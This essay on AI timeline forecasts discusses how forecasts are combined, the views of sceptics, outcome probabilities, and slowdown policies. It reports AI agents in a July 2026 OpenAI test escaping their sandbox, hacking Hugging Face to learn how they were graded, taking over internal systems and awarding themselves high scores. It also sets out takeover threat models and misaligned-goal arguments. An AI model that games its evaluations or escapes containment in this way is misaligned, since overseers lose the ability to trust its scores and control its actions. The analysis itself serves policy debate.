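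Other ways of averaging give other answers. One can convert the probabilities to odds (60% is 1.5 to 1), multiply them together, take the cube root and convert back. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay about combining forecasts, one participant defended this as a sensible default while seeing a reasonable case for the simple average too. The choice matters most when someone is very confident:

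| Method | Forecasts of 60%, 30% and 5% | Forecasts of 60%, 30% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 32% | 30% |
| Average of the odds | 24% | 8% |

With odds, one very confident sceptic can outweigh two other people, which is reasonable only if he has earned his confidence.

Averaging can also produce a less confident forecast than the evidence justifies. Suppose two doctors each start at 50% on whether a patient has a disease, see different tests, and arrive at 70%. The average is 70%, but if the tests are independent, the two results together justify about 84%. AI forecasters seldom have such independent evidence, because they read the same charts and talk to one another. This makes overconfidence more likely. If they have all relied on a misleading benchmark, averaging will preserve the error, and their agreement will make the forecast look better supported than it is.

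Forecasters also have different evidence. It makes sense to give more weight to people who have seen unreleased models and data, with some allowance for the AI companies' financial interests. If the forecaster at 60% gets 70% of the weight and the others get 20% and 10%, the average rises from 32% to 48.5%. With the weights reversed, it falls to 15.5%. Choosing equal weights also involves a judgment about how much each forecaster knows.

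The most serious objection is that averaging ignores who has the better argument. When titotal found a bug in the AI Futures Project's first model, the right response was to fix it, and nobody proposed averaging the correct result with the faulty one. Ord's advice works best for disagreements that remain after this sort of checking. People who haven't followed the arguments can do little except average the forecasts, but anyone who has found a specific mistake should shift their own forecast away from those of the people who made it.

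A forecaster can also use a broad distribution to avoid making a judgement. A minister who hears "some time between next year and next century" may conclude that he can believe whatever he likes. Ord anticipates this by imagining a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts consider that possible too. Ord's 1 in 5 chance within five years is still a substantial claim. A forecaster also scores worse if her distribution is too broad. If she spreads her credence evenly over a century, she gives each year 1%, and if a SAR arrives in 2028, a rival who gave that year 20% will score better, having given the outcome twenty times the probability she did.

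### What the sceptics and the hedgers think

An average of 32% doesn't show why people disagree. Some who expect a long wait think today's methods lack something essential, while others think the methods work but will take decades to automate most jobs.

Gary Marcus thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, mainly learn statistical patterns, so they do well on problems like those in their training data and can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. In his view, they also produce fluent falsehoods because nothing in their design keeps an explicit record of what is true. He has argued for years that reliable AI needs to combine such learning with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI research. If he is right, the date of a SAR depends partly on when new ideas arrive, and trends in test scores are little help in predicting that. AI has since passed many tests much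 sooner than sceptics expected, which is evidence against the strongest versions of his view. But companies now let their models write and run programs and check proofs with formal software, which Marcus can reasonably call a step towards the hybrid he recommended. If so, he could be right about language models and a SAR could still arrive soon.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. A small child learns how objects behave by watching and touching them, and most of that knowledge never appears in text. He wants AI to learn a model of the world and use it to predict the consequences of its actions and plan. He has also argued that a system which writes one word at a time will accumulate errors. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that n steps all go right is (1 − e)ⁿ.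 If e is 0.1%, that chance is 37% for 1,000 steps and under 1% for 5,000.

The formula assumes that the system never notices a mistake. If it catches and repairs nine in ten, the chance of getting through 5,000 steps rises to about 61%. Time horizons could hardly have grown as they have if errors accumulated uncorrected. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer, but a SAR would do most of its work in code. It might not need a child's understanding of objects, or it might discover the method LeCun is looking for.

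Erdil doesn't think today's methods are a dead end, but he expects full automation to need many separate abilities, including some that people find so easy they forget to count them, such as keeping track of a messy project for months. AI has improved fastest where training examples are plentiful and answers are easy to check, so its best results make the other abilities look closer than they are. Past gains have also needed enormous increases in computing power, which can't continue at the same rate for much longer. He doubts that automated researchers could make up for the slowdown, because they would need computing power for their own experiments. The forecasters with earlier dates accept nearly all of these points but disagree with him about how much they matter. If better software can replace most of the missing computing power, Erdil's date is much too late.

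Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, but his own distribution is broad. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough in one sense, mainly needs to become less confused and better at acting on its own, and is quickly doing so. Recursive self-improvement could bring the date forward, but he says he doesn't know how fast it would go and doubts anyone else does. A shortage of computing power, or an inability to keep learning after training, could push it back.

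He puts a 25% probability on dates after 2045, mostly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly out of respect for people such as Narayanan and Kapoor. No model produces a figure like this, and 15% or 35% would be as easy to defend. But giving those dates no probability would mean claiming that his whole picture of AI is certainly right.

Alexander also describes how he chooses between two well-informed friends. He prefers Eli Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly because he tends to agree with Lifland in conversation and partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow progress. He also cites a "cowardly" deference to outside opinion. This is roughly what Ord recommends, though Alexander gives the arguments some weight.

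### Whether the evidence of late 2026 justifies narrower forecasts

METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before should move most people's dates earlier. But the median can move earlier without the distribution becoming narrower. Suppose a forecaster thinks a SAR will arrive by the end of 2030 if current methods are good enough, and is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2031 to 2080 if they aren't.

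| Credence that current methods are good enough | Date by which a SAR is 90% likely |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2070 |
| 67% | 2065 |
| 80% | 2055 |
| 85% | 2047 |
| 90% | 2030 |

Raising her credence from 50% to 80% moves the 90% date by only fifteen years, while raising it from 80% to 90% moves the date by another twenty-five. She can therefore become much more confident that a SAR is close and still have an 80% interval that spans decades. The interval becomes short only when she has almost ruled out the slower possibility.

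The AI Futures Project's forecasters differ on this point. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 90% dates for an automated coder are forty years apart. Kokotajlo's is April 2030, which leaves only a 10% chance that all possible obstacles together, including those nobody has thought of, will delay it past then. METR's report alone doesn't justify that much confidence. It is good evidence that AI already speeds up research, but Marcus, LeCun and Erdil mostly have doubts about a later stage, when AI would have to do the research without people.

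Ord's distribution from early 2026 now looks too cautious about the next few years. It gave his milestone only about a 10% chance before 2029, and later evidence has mostly pointed towards faster progress. Its long tail is easier to defend. Forecasters would have reason to shorten it if AI carried out several months of original research without help and produced results that outside experts could confirm. If progress stalled through 2027 while companies kept adding computing power, that would be a reason to make the tail heavier again.

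## Why a forecast of timing does not settle the outcome

People who agree that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2028 can still disagree about whether its makers will control it, whether many people will use it, and whether people will be better off. Trends in test scores and time horizons are evidence about the date but help little with these other questions.

### A chain of probabilities

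Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain very capable AI will exist by a certain date. If it does, she thinks there is a 70% chance that people will control it. If they do, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be widely used and, if it is, an 80% chance that it will leave most people better off. Her probability that all of this happens is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 14%.

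| What happens | Her probability | If she becomes certain the AI will arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The AI doesn't arrive by the date | 50% | 0% |
| It arrives and people fail to control it | 15% | 30% |
| People control it, but most don't benefit | 21% | 42% |
| People control it and most benefit | 14% | 28% |

Becoming certain about the date doubles both her probability of a good outcome and her probability of losing control, and a good outcome is still far from likely.

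In conversation, people easily lose track of the difference between predicting when superhuman AI will arrive and predicting what will follow. An audience persuaded by a speaker's chart that AI is coming soon may also accept his claim that it will end disease or humanity. He may have had good grounds for being 90% confident about the date without ever having estimated the probability of those outcomes. A good record of predicting AI test scores can also make him sound like an authority on what governments and companies will do with the AI, which requires quite different knowledge.

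The same calculation applies to chains of events that end in disaster. If the forecaster gives a 60% chance that losing control would kill most people, her probability of that disaster is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 9%, or 18% if she is certain the AI will arrive. The argument that we're finished because AI will overtake us by 2028 leaves out the last two steps.

The links can also affect each other. Suppose she thinks people have a 50% chance of controlling the AI if it comes early and an 80% chance if they have another decade to prepare. If she considers early and late arrival equally likely, the overall chance of control is 65%. If new evidence raises the chance of early arrival to 80%, the chance of control falls to 56%. Evidence of faster progress would then make her less optimistic about the outcome, even if she looks forward to the benefits.

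A long chain of steps, like a detailed scenario, can make almost any outcome look improbable. A competent government would make several of the later steps more likely at once, so a forecaster who has assumed success in the early steps should usually raise the probabilities of the later ones. There may also be other routes to the same end. The 14% is only the chance of benefiting from this particular AI by this date, and people might gain a great deal from weaker systems.

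### Amodei's dates and benefits

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been more confident about dates than about benefits. In January 2025, in a remark quoted by Forethought, he said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later, in Anthropic's statement on an AI summit in Paris, he was nearly certain that there would be a "country of geniuses" by 2030. He was much less definite about the consequences, mentioning potentially greater opportunities than any earlier technology had offered, but also "serious risks to be managed".

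Amodei had described the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay that deliberately sets the date aside. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and asked what might happen in the five to ten years after it arrived "if everything goes right". He therefore assumed the first two links of the chain and guessed at the others. The essay covers physical and mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work. Its best-known prediction is that AI would compress 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years.

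Amodei's argument starts from his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

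Amodei accepts that intelligence can't speed up everything. Suppose a discovery takes six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the discovery would still take four years instead of ten, a speedup of only 2.5 times. Amodei reaches a tenfold speedup by assuming that many discoveries are independent, so AI can work on them in parallel. He is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in one year because each experiment would have to wait for the last.

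He worries less about clinical trials than one might expect. He says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months.

This is a serious argument, but the tenfold figure is a personal estimate by someone who has worked in the field, and he says that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong". He calculates that, on an aggressive schedule for AI, the medical advances could come within 7–12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. Those dates depend on AI arriving early, people controlling it, and intelligence speeding up biology as much as he guesses.

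In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel about the dangers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expected the country of geniuses within a year or two and was still optimistic, but only if governments and AI companies were candid with the public and took the threats more seriously. By September he was calling for the industry to slow down. His forecast dates have hardly changed since early 2025, but he has put more emphasis on the conditions for a good outcome.

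### An optimist who rules out disaster

Other optimists attach no such conditions. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Liron Shapira debated the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan (not Arvind Narayanan, the critic of AI risk probabilities). Prakash Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year and thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human. His timeline resembles those of the most alarmed forecasters, but he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero".

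He reasons that many parties compete in AI and somebody has to pay for every data centre, so he expects the market to keep any one AI from taking control of the future. This is some evidence against a takeover by a single system, but it doesn't rule out many competing AIs gradually sidelining people. An AI that can earn or steal money could also pay for its own data centres.

Zero is also a peculiar number to choose. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who starts at zero stays there whatever she observes, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Shapira asked whether an incident far more shocking than any so far could change his guest's mind. He answered that he already expected much crazier things to happen, and even allowed that all biological creatures might die. (He gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have swapped every human body for silicon, which he evidently doesn't count as doom.)

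### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are about as confident in the opposite direction. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They decline to say when this will happen. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 can therefore agree with them, and they wouldn't be proven wrong if nobody built it in 2027 or 2028.

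Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly. Its goals may therefore match what they rewarded only in situations like those in training. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar is a source of energy, and then invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly strange goals, to need resources that people also need, and to be capable of taking them.

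Yudkowsky and Soares defend their confidence by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will go in hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. A beginner playing chess against the best program can predict that he will lose, even though he can't predict the program's moves. If he could, he would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares think the date of superintelligence and the details of the disaster are hard to predict, like the moves, while the result is easy.

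They are right that such predictions exist, but the analogy can't show that this is one of them. We know ice melts because we have a tested theory of heat and have watched it happen countless times. In chess, we also know what the program is trying to do, because its programmers built it to win. The comparison with chess therefore supports the claim that people would lose a fight with a superintelligence, but not the claim that there would be a fight. If a superintelligence would win 95% of the time, the chance of defeat is about 29% when the chance of a fight is 30%, and about 90% when the chance of a fight is 95%.

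Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that very few of the goals an AI could have are compatible with human survival. But developers don't pick goals at random. They reward helpful behaviour, test the result and correct some of what goes wrong, so the outcome may depend on how well they do this. It is much less clear whether this will work on a system clever enough to recognise a test, and if it fails with a superintelligence, there might be nobody able to correct the failure. That is a good reason to be afraid, but it is far from enough to make human extinction nearly certain.

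Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil also treated timing and outcome as separate questions when they met in November 2026. According to Patel's (2026) summary of the conversation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this difference wasn't huge and that civilisation needed a plan either way. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat us and how much it matters that present ones mostly seem nice, and they would still disagree about this if Erdil adopted Kokotajlo's dates.

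### What Christiano's probabilities refer to

Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member, is also alarmed, but his probabilities leave room for other outcomes. In November 2026 he gave the three public Hinton Lectures in Toronto and a long interview to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Retellings often conflate his figures. In the table below, the "coin flip" and the "high risk" come from the transcript that Christiano and Wiblin published, and the other three figures come from Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

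| Event | Probability | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Maybe 1 in 3 | Within a year | Development continues on its current path and doesn't slow |
| AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% | Within a year | None stated |
| AI takeover | "Significantly more than" 10% | Within a year | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much |
| AI takeover | "Something like a coin flip" | None stated | People build AI as quickly and as easily as they can |
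| AI takeover | "High risk" | Within three years | None stated |

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals run things on Earth as people do now, and that trying to stop them would be as futile as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during a takeover or soon after, but he doesn't equate takeover with extinction.

The 1-in-3 figure is often quoted as the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government, wording that comes from Patel's summary. Christiano's own sentence mentions only superintelligence, though elsewhere in the interview, as Mowshowitz quotes him, he calls it urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. The summary is a fair reading of his view, but it gives the probability that AI will be able to overthrow the government, not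 that it will try. A month earlier, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reported the same distinction. Christiano saw a real chance that within six to eighteen months people would find it very hard to prevail against AI systems "if they wanted to escape human control".

The 1 in 3 assumes that nobody slows down, while the 10% appears to allow for the possibility that somebody does, so we can't divide the 10% by the 1 in 3 and conclude that he gives superintelligence a 30% chance of taking over. The figures do set rough limits on the probability of a takeover within a year if nobody slows down. He says it is significantly above 10%, and it can't be much above a third if a takeover that soon would require superintelligence. The coin flip doesn't conflict with these limits, because it has no one-year deadline.

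Newspapers also drop conditions when they retell a forecast. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reported that Christiano had compared the probability of a takeover to a coin flip "in the coming years". The article left out his condition, that people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and added the time frame. It also put the coin flip right after his remark that the risk would be exceptionally high even with effective policies, so readers could easily think he expected even odds whatever governments did. He had said he hoped the probability was much lower, because he didn't expect people to develop AI in the fastest way.

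Christiano concedes much of the case against numerical probabilities. He said in the first lecture that no quantitative model or reference class could show whether the chance of a takeover was 10% or 50%, so any number was an opinion. His time frame also varied, with real risk within six to twelve months on the first night and within six to eighteen on the second, according to BetaKit (2026).

Christiano's evidence about control comes partly from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During a test in a supposedly isolated environment, AI agents found that cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks and that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. They reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, to learn how OpenAI was grading them. In less than a week they had effectively taken over parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving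 themselves high scores. Christiano thinks a takeover would go almost the same way, except that the AIs would also see people as obstacles and aim for full control.

The incident is good evidence that companies can't yet keep their AI inside the limits they set, but weaker evidence that AI would go on to seize a government. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that such an incident could snowball, but suspects that many people don't believe it. He also lists ways it might end better, such as the AI getting its reward and then ceasing to seek further control, or people noticing before the damage became irreversible. How likely these endings are depends on the goals of future systems, which nobody can infer from measurements of their abilities.

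### From ability to use

Even AI that works and stays under control does most people little good until they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to change the economy and society, even if its abilities improve quickly. Researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations slowly change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because replacing the steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners also rearranged the machines and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still in high-risk uses, such as medicine, because people rightly want evidence that a system is safe.

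In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about twenty years to reach most jobs after it had become invaluable for them, and shortens this because AI has so far spread faster. His median date for AI that could do 90% of these jobs is 2034, so he seems to expect AI to do half of them around the mid-2040s.

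AI might also speed up its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s had to find people to install them, write software for them and train the staff. Alexander points out that sufficiently capable AI could do all this itself, starting the day after the company signed the contract. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of being able to do most knowledge work. His median for adoption is ten years, so on his estimates superhuman AI will probably arrive while companies are still introducing the earlier systems.

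This reply works well where the obstacle is a shortage of skilled labour, but less well where a hospital needs a regulator's permission or customers don't want to deal with a machine. Alexander attributes almost all his probability of a delay longer than ten years to regulation, though he notes that it has delayed even Waymo, the driverless taxi company, by only about five years. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale therefore seems likely for heavily regulated work but too slow for jobs that a company can give to AI without anyone's permission.

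Wide use doesn't guarantee that people will be better off, either. If AI doubled an economy's output but data centre owners took all the gains, and wages fell because AI did the same work for less, most people would be poorer. Anthropic said in its 2025 statement that governments would eventually need policies to ensure everyone shared in the benefits.

Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more reliably than it delays the dangers. A new drug helps nobody until doctors prescribe it, but AI can do harm before it is adopted, as when agents still in testing hacked Hugging Face. In the takeover that Christiano describes, AI first gains control of the company that made it, then spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies. Wide adoption would make this easier, because AI would already be running more of the economy, but the first step doesn't require it.

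## How to act on forecasts that remain uncertain

Research funders and governments have to act before forecasters agree on when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive. A funder has to award this year's grants whether the date is 2027 or 2045, and a government has to decide whether to slow AI companies down. Even if an early arrival is unlikely, both can reasonably devote a large share of their effort, though not all of it, to preparing for one.

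### How much effort an early date deserves

Take a charity that divides its budget between two kinds of work. One helps only if superhuman AI arrives early, which has probability p, and the other helps only if it arrives late. The charity spends a share x on the early case and the rest on the late one. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending does the same amount of extra good. The first million then achieves far more than the tenth, because the charity funds its best projects first. If S and L are the values of effort in the early and late cases, the expected benefit (leaving out a constant for the size of the budget) is

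pS × ln(x) + (1 − p)L × ln(1 − x).

The charity has found the best split when moving another pound from one side to the other would gain nothing:

pS ÷ x = (1 − p)L ÷ (1 − x), so x = pS ÷ (pS + (1 − p)L).

With p = 20%, S = 3 and L = 1, the early case should get 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8), or 43% of the budget. If p rises to 50%, the early case should get 75%.

| Chance of early arrival | Early share if S = 3 | Early share if S = 1 | Early share if S = 0.5 |
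|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 43% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 92% | 80% | 67% |

(L is 1 throughout.)

An early date deserves more effort than its probability alone would justify only if effort achieves more in that case. Toby Ord, in Forethought, gives one reason to think it does: fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so each person's work makes more difference. But Mowshowitz hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. If he is right, most work aimed at that case achieves little, except work that delays superintelligence.

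The late case still gets some of the money because its first few projects are so valuable. In almost every cause, returns diminish because good projects run out. If returns never diminished, the charity should put all its money into one case. With S = 3, that would be the late case if p were below 25% and the early case if p were above 25%.

Small errors in the probability used to split a budget also do little harm. A charity that gives the early case a 30% probability when it should have used 20% spends 56% of its budget on that case instead of 43%, which does as much harm as losing about 4% of the budget. Using 50% instead of 20% does as much harm as losing 21%. A funder can therefore ignore most arguments between forecasters who are ten percentage points apart.

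### Work that pays off late

Ord warns against planning for whichever credible date is most convenient, as the mayor in his example does by ignoring the volcano, and against waiting for certainty. Waiting is often sensible, but here the uncertainty will probably last until the events are happening, so a government that waits is in effect choosing the blunt, hurried measures that will be the only ones left by then.

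Toby Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival. People who already work on AI risk may instead be preparing too little for later arrival. They hear many more appeals for work that produces results within a year or two than for work that takes ten years, such as founding a research field or training students. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

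Ord nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close. He now estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. On his early-2026 forecast, there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For someone who has since raised that chance to 50%, it keeps only half. The book could still be the best choice, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

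If superhuman AI arrives late, it will also arrive in a different world. By 2035 there may be different leading companies, double-digit unemployment and a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers. Ord therefore advises people planning for late dates not to rely on whoever holds power today, and not to say things that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for years.

Under Mowshowitz's test, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if 2027 turns out not to matter. A safety institute that opens in 2029 fails because it is too late, and a campaign group that runs out of money in December 2027 fails because it has no fallback. The test suits a government or a movement better than one person, who can't be both a full-time campaigner and a doctoral student. Individuals can specialise in one case as long as somebody else covers the other.

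### Four ways to decide on a slowdown

Suppose a government is considering whether to slow frontier AI development for a year. If no SAR is near, companies lose revenue, useful products arrive late, and the public may refuse a second slowdown when one is needed. If a SAR is near, researchers gain a year to learn how to control it, but the delay also does more harm, because the postponed systems would have been more useful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, a year's delay would cause many other families to lose someone shortly before a cure arrives.

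The table gives invented losses, in arbitrary units, with the cost of the delay included.

| Choice | Expected loss if a SAR was near | Expected loss if no SAR was near |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 |
| Slow down for a year | 70 | 10 |

**Maximising expected value.** A slowdown saves 30 if a SAR is near and wastes 10 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile if the chance that a SAR is near exceeds 25%. This is the only one of the four methods that uses every probability and loss, but its answer is no better than the guesses behind them. If a slowdown would save only 15, for example, the threshold rises to 40%.

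The government can look for a choice that does tolerably well across many futures by asking how much worse each choice could turn out than the best alternative. Carrying on could be worse by 30 and slowing down by only 10, so it slows down, without needing to know how likely a SAR is. But if the list of futures includes one in which a reckless rival ignores the slowdown, gets a SAR first and causes a loss of 150, slowing down could be worse by 50, so it would carry on. The disagreement is then about which futures to include rather than when a SAR will arrive, and in practice that means arguing about China.

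**Keeping options open.** A government can lift a slowdown, but nobody can undo an AI's escape or the theft of its software, which favours slowing down. However, whoever slows down may never regain a lost lead. Preparing the means to slow down without yet using them would sacrifice less. In June, according to Quartz, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic thinks a pause would hold only if the leading companies all took part and could show that they had slowed. Governments cannot arrange either condition in a week. Paul Christiano, as Christiano and Wiblin report, wants to slow down now partly to allow time to build the security and governance needed for a sharper slowdown later.

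The government can carry on but commit to slowing down when some measurement reaches a set level, called a trigger, such as AI doubling the pace of research. With a 50% chance that a SAR is near, the expected loss is 50 if the government never slows down and 40 if it slows down now. With a perfect trigger, the expected loss is 35, because the government slows down only when it needs to. If the trigger fails a fraction q of the time when a SAR is near, the expected loss is 35 + 15q, so the trigger is better than slowing down now only if q is less than a third.

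A trigger can easily be that unreliable. In its August report, Anthropic judged that it was below its own threshold for extra precautions, but METR thought the company might already have crossed it. A trigger is worth having only if someone outside the company takes the measurement and the response is prepared in advance. If either condition is missing, a government that thinks a SAR is quite likely soon does better to slow down early, provided its rivals do too.

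### Pausing and pacing

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies aren't on track to align a SAR, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training a SAR built soon, and perhaps the model itself. This weakens the usual case for racing, since a country gains little from building a SAR first if its rival can copy it.

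The AI Futures Project published its longer-term proposal, *AI 2040*, in July. It is explicitly a recommendation. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each verifies that the other complies. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people can't prevent superintelligence forever, but they can slow it down until the world is ready.

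The plan would hardly feel like a pause. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth would still roughly double every year in the scenario, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work. If the forecast behind the plan is right, people would wait an extra decade for any benefits of superintelligence. If it is wrong, and nobody could have built superintelligence before 2045 anyway, the agreement would mostly spend money on inspections and stop some harmless research. A bigger weakness than these drawbacks is that the plan relies on two governments that distrust each other.

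Amodei wants something milder, which he calls pacing. In September he proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He proposed this because AI was speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

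Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023, but he now sees a reason to. He argues that studying dangerous AI with the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time well. This is a good argument for slowing down late, but it doesn't show how late companies can safely start.

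*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the idea into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the last principle as safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Amodei suggests a speed limit that bars a much more capable new model from capabilities research for 60 to 90 days and lets an agency extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

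In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI is six generations from escaping human control, a delay of 14 days per generation would total 84 days. On the same assumption, the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, which at least reaches the lower end of Amodei's extra year or two. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Scott Alexander has argued against stopping unilaterally, and Mowshowitz has criticised his argument.

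Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects it to bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can do this safely. He also asks whether Amodei would favour a pause if every relevant country joined it. This is the right question, because the answer would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

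### The case against slowing down

Donald Trump's objection is about competition. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each side therefore has a reason to suspect, or at least to claim, that a slowdown is a trick to help the other. Trump's argument has force only if the winner can control the AI it has built.

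Other opponents worry about who would write and enforce the rules. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the objections of Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company. He points out that Amodei, who says a great deal about controlling AI, says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Both dangers exist in any licensing system. A fixed waiting period is less open to abuse because it leaves officials little to decide, though Amodei's version would let an agency lengthen it.

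Some people doubt that AI companies are sincere when they propose slowing down. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. Such doubts are a reason to demand outside checks, but a slowdown could be wise even if the companies proposing it are acting out of self-interest.

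### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it, which they prefer to restricting AI. Governments would strengthen defences against attackers, protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents. They would also avoid concentrating AI in a few companies, because one failure there could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think attempts to keep AI from most people would create this weakness.

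Investing in resilience is a very good policy if the aim is to choose one that is tolerable across many futures. A hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software is safer whether the next attack comes from a SAR in 2027 or a human hacker in 2040. Resilience also keeps options open, and people can support it without believing a forecast.

Resilience does much worse if the forecasters with the earliest dates are right. Recovery requires working institutions, and an AI takeover might leave none. Many defences also take years to build. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a sudden takeover is improbable and that a policy built around it would make ordinary harms worse. So the two sides disagree mostly about whether anyone would be able to learn from the first serious failure. Resilience is the better policy if they would, but if not, a slowdown could give people time to build resilience.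 The two sides could start with measures they both support, such as incident reporting.

### Decisions since November 2026

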